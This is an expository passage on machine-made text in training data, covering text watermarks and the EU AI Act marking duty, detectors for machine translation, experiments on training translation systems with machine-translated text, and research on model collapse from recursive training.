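More rounds add evidence, but they don't give the model more choices. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models, and models trained on human ratings, tend to be more certain. Text from better models can therefore carry a weaker mark. Factual answers and computer code leave less room for a mark than essays do, and a translation may leave less still, because the original text already determines the content.

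Google tested SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot by giving some users watermarked responses and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. The ratings showed no significant difference, and Google put the watermark into regular use. This is strong evidence that users don't notice the mark. Filtering training data depends on how much of Gemini's text Google can later find on the web, which the experiment didn't measure.

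Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company adopted a version of the same method for its Claude models. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed marked models from the old Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the older models may leave no reliable mark when a customer changes the settings that control randomness. OpenAI's watermarking still focused mainly on images and audio in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

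### What a watermark misses

A watermark key can be used to detect only text that was marked with it. Anthropic's key can't be used to identify Gemini's output, and a negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Google's 2011 watermark had the same limitation, which matters more now that text from many companies' models appears on the web. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can also leave the watermark out, because SynthID-Text changes only how the program samples tokens.

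Developers could detect each other's output by sharing detectors, but access is limited so far. Anthropic offers its detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic doesn't mention rival developers who want to clean their training data.

Editing weakens the mark. Anthropic expects it to survive light changes, but a rewrite that replaces every word removes it. Claude's own translations carry a mark because Claude chooses every word, but if another system translates a marked text, the new words no longer follow the pattern. Savenkov's *What AI Watermarking Means for Automatic Translation* summarises an experiment in which one translation reduced detection from near certainty to little better than guessing. Savenkov runs a company that sells record-keeping for translation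 as an alternative, but the result is what one would expect from the method's design.

This weakness is serious for feedback loops because an error in a marked English article can pass into 30 unmarked translations, and a developer who collects them will train a model on the error without any warning.

Watermarks can also flag text that is partly human work. If a person writes an article and asks Claude to revise it heavily, the detector can't distinguish the result from an article that Claude wrote alone. A developer who discards all watermarked text would therefore lose some facts and ideas that came from people.

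Watermarked text can leave a detectable trace in a model trained on it. Savenkov describes work by Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta, who trained a model on text of which only 5% carried a watermark. They detected the watermark's pattern in the model's behaviour, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. A company could use this to check whether a finished model had been trained on marked text, though by then it would be too late to filter that text out.

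### The European marking duty

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. This duty, in Article 50(2), has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December, the deadline given in Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Breaking the Act's transparency rules can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act Update*.

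Marks must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems as far as technically possible. Around 190 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to comply. Search Engine Journal reports that the code doesn't require a watermark on free-form text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. This exemption makes sense because watermarks are hard to detect in short text, but it covers many comments, reviews and product descriptions.

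The law also exempts proofreading, but Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark can still flag proofread text. However, a light correction often leaves too few of Claude's own words for the watermark to be detected.

The duty should make more new machine-made text identifiable, including outside Europe, since Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide. But companies don't have to label text they generated and published before the rules applied, so developers still need ways to recognise unmarked text.

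### Detecting unmarked text in 2026

Good machine translations have become hard to recognise. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) asked three chatbots from 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, to tell human translations from machine ones without seeing the original. On English legislative text, the chatbots caught only 16 to 23% of the machine translations. They recognised 68 to 74% of the human ones, mainly because they tended to call everything human. Giving them six labelled examples didn't reliably help, though newer chatbots may do better.

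Classifiers trained for the task did better, especially on longer passages. One of them, XLM-R, scored 51% on single sentences of English medical text, where guessing would score 50%, and 86% on passages of up to 300 tokens. Each score is the average of the share of machine translations and the share of human translations that the classifier identified correctly.

A detector can catch most machine translations and still wrongly flag many human ones. On the medical passages, XLM-R caught 99% of the translations from systems it had seen in training and 93% of those from systems it had not. Its average score was only 86%, so it must have wrongly flagged about a quarter of the human translations. Losing that much would be a serious problem for a developer with little human text in a language.

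Better translations were often harder to detect. Yemanberhan and colleagues grouped machine translations by quality and found that the chatbots, given the six examples, flagged about 46% of the worst group and 16% of the best. A second classifier, mDeBERTa, fell from 88% to 55% on longer passages, although XLM-R stayed at about 82% throughout. A detector that misses mostly good translations is less harmful than its recall suggests, because the text that gets through contains fewer errors. That text may still make the training data less varied.

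A developer can also test whole collections, so that mistakes about single documents partly cancel out. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, measure three properties of a collection: how varied its vocabulary is, how often rare word sequences appear, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. They then compare these with text from before generative AI became common:

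distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f holds the three measurements, μ holds their averages in the older text, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. A large distance suggests contamination.

A simple threshold was meant to flag 5% of clean text, but it flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents, which are naturally repetitive. Using a separate sample of clean text to set the threshold for each subject brought the rate to between 4 and 7% for every type of text.

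The experiments were tiny, and much of the text came from templates. In one of them, vocabulary variety alone ranked collections by contamination slightly better than the combined score did. Myakala and colleagues also trained a small model on 37 batches of text, most of them machine-made, and tested it on eight invented facts. The machine-made text had done no measurable harm, so there was no damage for filtering to undo. When they removed three quarters of the batches, the filter began to discard human text containing the facts, and the model retained fewer of them.

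## How much machine-translated training data harms a translation system

Filtering out machine-translated text is worthwhile only if training on that text harms a system. Between 2011 and 2014, three teams tested whether it does by training translation systems with and without it. A modest share of machine translations hardly changed a system's overall score, but a large share could lower it, especially if the system was already good. The share is largest for small languages, but researchers have mostly counted the machine translations in those languages without testing how they affect the next system.

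### Simard's experiments

Simard (2014), in *Clean Data for Training Statistical MT*, deliberately mixed machine translations into clean training text and measured the effect on phrase-based systems. Simard took three collections of human translations and machine-translated their source sentences, so that each sentence had both a human and a machine translation and the two could be mixed in any proportion. Google Translate would have been a realistic choice for the machine translations, but Google might have trained it on the same collections, so Simard used other systems.

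| Collection | Direction | Clean sentence pairs at the start | System that made the machine versions | Its BLEU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl (European Parliament debates) | English to French | 222,000 | Phrase-based | 26.1 |
| EMEA (European Medicines Agency documents) | French to English | 93,000 | Phrase-based | 31.3 |
| GALE (texts from a US defence research programme) | Chinese to English | 60,600 | Rule-based | 19.7 |

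Simard added text to each clean set, up to eight times the set's size, and 0, 5, 25, 50 or 100% of the added text was machine-translated. The machine-translated text came in whole documents, or in blocks of 50 sentences where the collection had no document boundaries. This matters because a rare term tends to appear in only a few documents, so a system may learn the term's translation from a single document.

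At 5% contamination, the added text helped almost as much as clean text did, and some of the differences weren't statistically significant. The benefit shrank as the machine-translated share rose, disappearing at about 50% for Europarl and somewhere above 50% for the medical documents. When all the added text was machine-translated, both systems did worse than when trained on their clean text alone. The Chinese–English system improved at every level of contamination, even when all the added text was machine-translated.

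### Better or worse than the system being trained

Simard noticed that the Chinese–English system was much weaker than the one that produced its machine-translated training data. Trained on clean text alone, it scored 14.0 BLEU, against 19.7 for the other system. Simard conjectured that a system can improve only if the added translations are better than its own.

Another possible explanation was that the Chinese translations came from a rule-based system, which makes different mistakes from a statistical one. Earlier work had shown that the two kinds can complement each other. Simard therefore went back to Europarl, where both systems were phrase-based, and varied the initial amount of clean text. All the added text was now machine-translated by the system that scored 26.1.

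With 12,500 clean pairs, the Europarl system started at 22.4 BLEU, gained from every addition, and eventually passed 26.1. With 200,000 clean pairs, it started at 29.5, and every addition made it worse. These results fit the conjecture, and they can't be due to a difference between rule-based and statistical translation.

A system that started with 50,000 sentence pairs lost 1 BLEU point when Simard doubled its training text with machine translations, but regained it with further additions. A comparison of average scores can't explain this pattern. One likely reason is that even a worse translator's output contains some words missing from the system's training text, and more output supplies more of them.

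With enough machine-translated training text, the medical systems all ended up close to the 31.3 points of the system that had produced it, whatever their starting score. Nearly all of that system's tendencies must have passed to the systems trained on its output. In terms of loop gain, the surviving fraction was probably close to 1.

If the conjecture is right, the same machine-translated text on the web can help one company and hurt another. A newcomer with little data would learn from systems better than its own. The company with the best system would mostly collect translations worse than its own, including output from its earlier versions. Antonova and Misyurev warned in 2011 that a large share of automatic translations in the training data makes it hard to outperform the system that produced them.

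### Lost medical terms

BLEU averages over a whole test, so it can miss damage to particular words. Simard compared translations by the medical system before and after adding eight times as much text, all of it machine-translated:

| French | Trained on clean text | After the addition |
|---|---|---|
| *effets indésirables* | side effects | adverse effects |
| *notice* | package leaflet | notice |
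| *taux moyen de neutrophiles* | average neutrophil count | average rate of neutrophils |

"Adverse effects" is good English, but it wasn't the agency's standard term in that sentence. "Notice" is worse, because an English reader might not realise it means the leaflet in the box. A translator who has to deliver consistent terminology would need to correct all three.

A translation system may lose the right term because wrong translations outnumber correct ones in its training data. Suppose the clean text translates *notice* as "package leaflet" 100 times, and the added text contains the word another 800 times. If a machine translated all 800 as "notice", the official term accounts for only 100 of 900 uses, or 11%, and the system will normally choose the wrong one. If machines translated only a fifth of the added text and the rest uses the official term, "package leaflet" accounts for 740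 of the 900 uses, and the system will still normally choose it.

Mild contamination may do so little harm partly because a wrong translation has to become the most common one, or come close to it, before the output changes. Rare terms have much less of this protection.

Contamination also improved some translations. The Europarl system trained on clean text left the English word "randomness" untranslated in a French sentence, while the contaminated system translated it. Simard thought some of the contaminated system's sentences were more fluent and closer in meaning than the clean system's, though they received lower BLEU scores because they differed from the reference translation. Machine-translated training text may therefore do less harm than the scores suggest when readers only want the gist, and more when they need exact terms.

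### What a perfect filter would gain

Simard knew which sentences were machine-translated and could therefore remove exactly those and retrain the system. No real detector could find them more accurately. Removing them made a negligible difference in most cases with less than 20% contamination, which Simard considered the realistic range. Simard concluded that anyone who wanted better translations in general should probably not invest heavily in a detector.

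Filtering helped more when contamination was high and there was a lot of added text. But it hurt the Chinese–English system when all the added text was machine-translated. That text had been improving the system, and the perfect filter removed all of it, which returned the score to 14.0 BLEU.

Simard deliberately chose harsh conditions in two respects. First, the contaminated text covered the same subjects as the clean text, so it added less new vocabulary than web pages on other subjects might have. Second, the machine-translated text was in the language the system was learning to produce. A system learning to translate from Chinese to English received human Chinese paired with machine-translated English, so it learned to imitate machine output. It would still have learned to write human English if only the Chinese had been machine-translated.

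The 20% figure is the main source of doubt, because Simard had no measurement of how much of the web was machine-translated and expected the share to vary widely by language and subject. The true figure could be far higher for the languages where Microsoft had made estimates.

### Filters on real web pages

Rarrick and colleagues cite an unpublished study in which their Microsoft team estimated the machine-translated share of all web content in seven languages. It was 52% for Lithuanian, 50% for Latvian, 47% for Romanian and 46% for Slovak, but 25% for Slovenian, 13% for Hungarian and 12% for Estonian. They don't explain how the team made these estimates, so the figures are best treated as rough.

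They then tested whether removing such text helped. Their classifier ranked millions of sentence pairs from the web by how likely they were to be good human translations. They added the top-ranked pairs to a trusted set of human translations and trained a statistical system on the result. For comparison, they trained other systems using either the same number of randomly chosen web pairs or all the web pairs.

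The table gives BLEU scores for the filtered system that did best on each test. The random sample beside it is the same size.

| Test (language paired with English) | Trusted text only | With top-ranked web pairs | With random web pairs | With all web pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian, mixed subjects | 21.5 | 30.1 | 25.4 | 29.7 |
| Latvian, news | not given | 15.1 | 15.5 | 15.2 |
| Romanian, mixed subjects | 17.1 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 42.1 |
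| Romanian, news | 19.2 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Japanese, news | 12.3 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 13.3 |
| German, news | 12.3 | 13.3 | 13.5 | 15.6 |

Filtered data outscored the full data only on the mixed Latvian test, by 0.4 points. That score was the best among four sizes of filtered data, so luck may explain some of the margin. Still, training on one million selected pairs worked at least as well as training on all 2.7 million, so the 1.7 million pairs the team discarded had added nothing useful for that test.

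The gain from adding all the web text matters more than the effect of the filter. The added text raised the mixed Latvian score by 8.2 points (first and last columns), even though the team had estimated that half of the Latvian web was machine-translated.

Rarrick and colleagues suggest that the results on news were poor because their classifier had learned a bias towards certain subjects and because the data it selected contained fewer different words. The classifier scored whole documents and gave similar documents similar scores, so the top-ranked documents repeated the same words. A random sample covered more documents and therefore more words.

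They tried two fixes. The first kept a low-ranked sentence if it contained a rare word. With this change, the Romanian system scored 0.54 points higher on news than it did with the full data, but the other languages didn't improve. The second put the low-ranked sentences in a separate phrase table, which the system would mainly use when it had no better match. The Latvian system then scored 0.59 points higher on news than it did with the full data, but it did much worse on the mixed test. Simard later proposed similar measures, apparently without testing them.

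In a cleaner comparison at Yandex, Antonova and Misyurev trained one system on a million Russian–English sentence pairs that had passed their filter. For a second system, they kept the amount of text the same but replaced 35% of the pairs with ones the filter had rejected as machine-translated. Across six comparisons, the contaminated system's BLEU score ranged from 0.16 points lower to 0.06 points higher. These differences are tiny compared with the clean systems' scores of about 21 from Russian into English and 16 from English into Russian.

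Two features of the test may have made the damage look smaller than it was. Both systems used the same language model, trained only on clean text, which would have favoured natural wording even when the contaminated phrase table contained worse options. The filter also made mistakes, so the rejected text included some human translations. On the other hand, the test sentences came from the clean collection, which should have favoured the clean system.

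Simard's conjecture offers a further explanation. On the same test sentences, Google's online system scored 25.4 when translating from Russian into English, and Microsoft's scored 23.9. If much of the machine-translated text came from systems like those, it was better than Yandex's test system could produce.

### From one generation to many

All of these experiments stopped after one round of training, so none tested a feedback loop. In Simard's experiment, the machine translations also came from a different system than the one being trained.

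The recursion for loop gain allows a rough guess at how much harm would build up over repeated rounds of training. If 35% of the text in every generation comes from the previous version of the same system, and all the errors in that text survive, the gain is 0.35. The harm from contamination then levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.35), or about 1.5 times, the harm in the first contaminated generation. Yandex's largest loss of 0.16 BLEU points would grow to about 0.25, which few users would notice.

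The small loss over one generation is reassuring about a statistical system's average score at this level of contamination, but it doesn't show how many terms are close to the point where a wrong translation becomes the most common. For terms like the medical ones, a wrong translation can take over completely once it reaches that point.

### Neural systems

Google announced its neural translator two years after Simard's paper, and the older results may not apply to neural systems. A phrase-based system relies on counts from its training data, so many good examples usually outweigh a few bad ones. *There's no Data Like Better Data*, by Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2023), points out that neural networks are good at memorising parts of their training data, so a few bad examples can seriously affect the output. The paper also takes for granted that text collected from the web now contains machine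 translations.

Experiments with other kinds of bad data support this concern. Simard cites work by Goutte and colleagues in which statistical systems were almost unaffected when 30% of their sentence pairs didn't match. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Khayrallah and Koehn found neural systems less robust than statistical ones to many kinds of noise. The worst kind was sentence pairs whose "translation" was a copy of the original, which could lead the neural system to copy its input instead of translating it. But a fluent machine translation is a much milder fault than an untranslated sentence, so this is indirect evidence about contamination.

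The closest test of Simard's conjecture on neural systems comes from Google. In *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset*, Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag (2024) trained small neural translators from scratch on translations by PaLM 2, a large language model. PaLM 2 produced 512 candidate German translations of each passage of English news, and a second model chose the one it rated highest. A translator trained on fewer than a million of these passages scored 80.6 on Comet22, an automatic measure of translation quality. The same kind of translator scored 78.8 when trained on 296 million sentence pairs from a standard collection, most of it from the web.

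The result fits the conjecture's prediction for a teacher much better than its pupil, but the training sets differed in more than whether people or machines had translated them. The machine-made examples were passages of several sentences, while the web examples were single sentences. The test used whole paragraphs, and the team found that training on longer passages mattered a lot for it. The 296 million web pairs probably contained some machine translations too. Choosing the best of 512 candidates was apparently not essential, because PaLM 2's ordinary translations worked even better when the team trained from scratch.

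Finkelstein and colleagues used machine translations deliberately. They knew which model had made each one, and they picked source texts that covered a wide range of content. A web crawl accidentally collects translations from many systems, some of them 15 years old. Nobody seems to have published a neural version of Simard's experiment that tests several levels of unwanted machine translation in the training data.

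Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, tested the extreme case for language models, which generate text rather than translate it. Kunz trained small English models only on text machine-translated into English from one of 24 languages, and compared them with models trained on the same amount of text originally written in English. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next word, so lower is better.

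With a gigabyte of training text, the model trained on original English had a perplexity of 15.3 on ordinary English web pages (lower is better). The best model trained on translations, which used text translated from Swedish, had a perplexity of 21.0. Part of that gap arose because the test pages came from the same collection as the original English training text. The gap was smaller on news articles from a different source, where the model trained on original English scored 11.8 and the best models trained on translations scored 13.3.

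The translated text was also less varied. The 100-megabyte sample of original English contained about 836,000 different words, while the translated samples had between 351,000 and 611,000. Models trained on better translations generally had lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.83 between the translator's BLEU score for a language and the model's perplexity. However, bad translations often came from small languages, whose texts may differ in other ways too.

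Kunz's results don't contradict those of Finkelstein and colleagues at Google, because Kunz compared machine translations with good original text, while the Google team compared them with a noisy collection from the web. Developers who have plenty of good text will make their system worse by replacing it with machine translations, but those who have only poor text may improve theirs.

Some evidence also comes from neural systems that learn repeatedly from their own translations. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) describes weak models trained by back-translation, in which a model's translations in one direction become training examples for the other. Without any other data, training could drift until the output no longer depended on the sentence being translated. Mixing in the right proportion of randomly paired sentences helped. These models started with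 little ability to translate, so a good commercial system is much less likely to fail this way.

### How much of the small-language web is machine-translated

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), by a team mainly from Amazon, measured translation on a far larger scale than Microsoft had. The team took pairs of matching sentences that other researchers had found in a public web archive and joined them into groups. If "hello" matched "hola" on one page and "olá" on another, all three went into one group. The groups contained 6.4 billion different sentences in 90 languages.

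The researchers used the number of languages in a group of translations as a clue to how the translations were made. Paying people to translate a web page into ten languages is expensive, but software can do it for almost nothing. If machines made most of the translations in large groups, those translations should be worse than the ones in small groups. The researchers found that they were, using a program that estimates quality by comparing a translation with its source. They also had language specialists sort 10,000 English sentences by topic.

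| Languages in the group | Share of all sentences | Average quality score | English sentences that were conversation or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 40.1% |

Together, the last three rows show that 57.1% of the sentences belonged to groups of three or more languages. The collection contains only sentences with at least one match in another language, and just 9.4% of the English sentences in the underlying archive had one, so 57.1% is not the share of the web that machines translated. Group size is also only a clue to machine translation, since people translate European Union laws into more than 20 languages.

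Sentences in small languages tended to be in larger groups, with an average size of 8.6 for the ten languages with the least data and 4.0 for the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues infer that machines made most of the translated text in the small languages, and a large part of all the web text in them. They have less evidence for this inference than for their other findings. They measured quality only between pairs of large languages, such as English and German. They also had no total sentence counts for the 36 smallest languages, so they couldn't calculate how much of the text in those languages was translated at all.

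Independent evidence supports the inference. ParaCrawl's developers, who collect parallel text from the web, told the team that removing pages made with common translation plug-ins discarded most of their text for small languages that popular translation systems support. In 2011, Google's researchers had found the same kind of plug-in code in about half of their Tagalog text.

The content was often poor even before it was translated. The team looked up a sample of the opinion sentences that appeared in eight or more languages. Most came from low-effort English articles that gave advice on subjects such as deciding to be happy or buying a first boat, and were probably published to earn advertising money. Even if every translation were perfect, a model for a small language could still learn from a great deal of this poor content.

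The archive dates from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots made machine-written text common. Many of its translations must have come from systems much worse than today's. If Simard's conjecture is right, training on them would harm a new system in languages that current systems translate well, because the old translations are worse than the new system's own output.

Thompson and colleagues measured how common machine translation is. They warn that training on machine-translated data could make models less fluent and more likely to invent things, but they didn't train a model to test this. For small languages, the evidence on the effects of such training is mixed. Latvian translation improved by 8.2 BLEU points with web text that was probably about half machine-translated, and Kunz cites work by Doshi and colleagues in which adding text translated from English improved models for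 Indian languages. Even mediocre translations can be useful when a language has almost no other data.

### Greenlandic Wikipedia

That reasoning fails when the translations are nonsense. On 12 September 2025, the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions agreed to close the Greenlandic one, for reasons given in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025). Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Some of the text came from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, more recently, from tools such as Google Translate. The only active administrator, who had studied the language academically, had to keep finding and deleting these translations.

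Bad articles on a small Wikipedia edition could do more damage than the same text elsewhere. Thompson and colleagues note that developers of large language models usually treat Wikipedia as high-quality text and repeat it several times in the training data. Filters that accept or reject whole sites would probably keep the bad articles too. For a language with little other text online, a few thousand such articles could make up much of a model's training data. If people then used that model to write new articles, its errors could end up in the training data for later models.

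Each step of this loop is plausible, and the committee's decision confirms that machine-made nonsense was getting into the encyclopedia. The committee was worried about misrepresenting Greenlandic to readers, which is reason enough to close the site. It didn't examine whether training on the articles had made any translation system worse, and no published test seems to have done so. Finding out would require comparing a system trained with machine-translated text to one trained without it, a comparison that is also missing for Google Translate. For Greenlandic, it may be hard to find enough human-written text to train the second system.

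## Repeated training on generated data: lost rare cases and growing error

The translation experiments stopped after one round of training on machine-made text. If each new model trains on the previous model's output, small losses can build up into model collapse. In the worst case, where no human data is added after the start, rare cases disappear first and error keeps growing. Keeping the original human data prevents most of this. Researchers still disagree about how much human data is enough, partly because they define "collapse" differently.

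### A bell curve that narrows

A normal distribution, or bell curve, is one of the simplest generative models. It has two parameters, the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose each generation draws 100 numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood. This method sets the new mean and variance to the values that make the 100 numbers most probable, which are the numbers' own average and their average squared distance from it.

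The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because numbers lie closer to their own average than to the mean of the curve they came from. For n numbers:

expected new variance = old variance × (n − 1)/n

With 100 numbers, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays constant, but the curve still eventually narrows in almost every run. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves only 99% of the original. After 100 generations, the median run has about 36% of its variance left with the correction and about 13% without it. A few runs with unusually wide curves keep the average up.

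*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) plots 25 runs with 100 numbers per generation. In every run, the width of the curve went to zero, but the means settled at different values. Each generation's mean differs from the previous one by a small random amount, and nothing corrects the difference, so the last model produces almost identical numbers centred on the wrong value.

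The number of generations this takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million numbers per generation, the expected variance would take about a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to narrow a large model's output noticeably within a few generations, at least for features that are common in the data.

### How a rare phrase disappears

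Rare features can go much faster. If a phrase has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 phrases, the chance that it never appears is:

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A successor that learns the frequencies exactly will give the missing phrase a probability of zero. No later model can produce it unless someone adds outside data.

Phrases die out much as surnames do. Each occurrence leads on average to one occurrence in the next dataset, but sometimes to none and sometimes to several. Let s be the chance that a single occurrence still has "descendants" after a given number of generations. It starts at 1, and each generation changes it as follows:

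new s = 1 − e^(−old s)

A phrase with c occurrences survives unless all c lines die out, so its chance of survival is 1 − (1 − s)ᶜ. Suresh and colleagues derive an equivalent formula, which gives these values for rare phrases in a large dataset:

| Occurrences in the original data | Present after 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
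| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

A phrase lasts for a number of generations roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start. Ordinary vocabulary therefore tends to last much longer than the names, technical terms and odd facts that a large collection may contain only once or twice.

Real language models are less limited than this, because they can combine familiar words into phrases they have never seen. They may therefore recover an unusual phrase that was lost, but not a fact such as the birthplace of a minor composer, which can't be worked out from grammar.

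### A language model trained on its own text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, published in *Nature* in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, when its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

They also list three sources of error. A finite sample misses some cases, as in the two examples above. A model may be too simple to represent the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. And training may not find the best parameters, even when the model could represent the data.

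The team further trained OPT-125m, Meta's small language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. This improved its perplexity from 115 to 34 (lower is better). They then had the model write the next 64 tokens after each 64-token passage in the collection. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next model. They ran the whole sequence five times and published sample outputs up to generation 9.

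When the team kept no original text, performance fell. They give the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points or that it rose from 20 to 28, though the second reading doesn't fit a starting score of 34. In another variant, they mixed a random 10% of the original text into each generation's data, and performance fell only slightly. That variant also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

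The sample outputs make the decline easier to see. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant sentences about architecture. The generation 5 model produced a list of languages, and the generation 9 model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Variety fell as errors rose. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues suspected repetition was the cause, so they penalised repeated phrases. Perplexity then doubled compared with the original experiment.

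The experiment probably exaggerates how quickly variety disappears. The models produced text with beam search, which keeps only a few of the most likely continuations, so every generation lost unlikely phrases because of this method as well as by chance. The model was also very small, even by 2024 standards.

Larger models can also perform worse when trained on model output than when trained on good human data. In *Regurgitative Training*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2024) adapted GPT-3.5 to German–English translation with 5,000 sentences from the European Parliament. The versions trained on translations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2 all did worse than the version trained on human translations. Even a fraction of the human data gave better results than all of the machine translations, which contained more errors and a less varied vocabulary. The experiment covered only one round of training,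 so it doesn't show whether the loss grows with repetition.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues discarded all or most of the original data at each round of training. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't usually do this. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and both human and machine-made text were presumably accumulating in those datasets.

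The team trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new set of the same size. The team replaced the old stories with the new ones in one version of the experiment and added the new ones to the old in the other. The table gives the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) on held-out original stories, where lower is better.

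| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulating | Generation 4, replacing | Generation 10, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, writing at low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million parameters | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama 2, 125 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

For GPT-2, replacing the data for ten generations raised perplexity from about 6 to 18. The damage was far worse at low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely words more often. Accumulating the data prevented the damage at both temperatures, and the models improved slightly.

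That improvement doesn't show that the machine-made stories were as good as the originals, because the accumulating models also trained on more text. A side experiment with a fifth of the stories allows a fairer comparison. One pass over the original stories gave a loss of 2.56. Adding three generations of machine-made stories lowered it to 2.28, but three passes over the originals alone helped more, lowering it to 1.99.

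GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "original" data here is generated. The experiment tests whether a sequence of models stays close to its starting data, wherever that data came from.

### Why accumulation limits the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of measurements. There are d measurements and T examples per generation, and random noise with variance σ² affects each example. Every model after the first learns from answers that its predecessors produced, with fresh noise added. The first model's expected error, measured as a squared distance from the truth, is:

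E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

When new data replace the old, each model equals the previous one plus a new random error. These errors add up, so the nth model has an expected error of n × E₁, where E₁ is the first model's expected error. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved this result.

When data accumulate, the nth model fits n equal blocks of data. The best fit to the earlier blocks is simply the previous model, and the newest block is centred on that model too, apart from its fresh noise. Averaging all n blocks gives:

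new model = previous model + new random error / n

Squaring turns the 1/n into 1/n², so the total error is:

E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many terms it has. An intermediate policy also discards the old data, but in each generation it draws more examples from the latest model, to match the size an accumulated pool would have reached. Its error grows with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which increases slowly but without limit.

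| Generation | Replacing | Replacing with ever larger sets | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. They show that accumulation works because it preserves the original data, not just because it provides more data. But the error under accumulation never drops below that of the first model. A thousand blocks of machine-made data add no information about the world, and a developer who ignored them all and kept the first model would have a lower error.

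### Drawing a fixed amount from the pool

Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute as the pool grows, so a developer may instead draw a fixed amount from it. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared this policy with replacement and full accumulation. With a fixed amount, they observed "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation" of the models' performance.

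If each generation adds as much text as the original collection contained, the original text is a tenth of the pool at generation 10 and a hundredth at generation 100. A developer who trains on the whole pool still uses all the original text, but one who trains on a random sample of fixed size uses less and less of it. Phrases missing from one sample remain in the pool, so a later sample can include them.

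A developer could avoid this dilution by always including the original text in the draw. Assuming a random draw is therefore reasonable for a developer who can't tell old human text from machine-made text, but it overstates the dilution for one who has kept a dated copy of an early crawl.

### Faces and molecules

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of repeatedly training image models: using only generated images, adding generated images to a fixed set of real ones, and mixing in new real images each time. They concluded that the fixed set of real images only delayed an inevitable decline in quality or variety.

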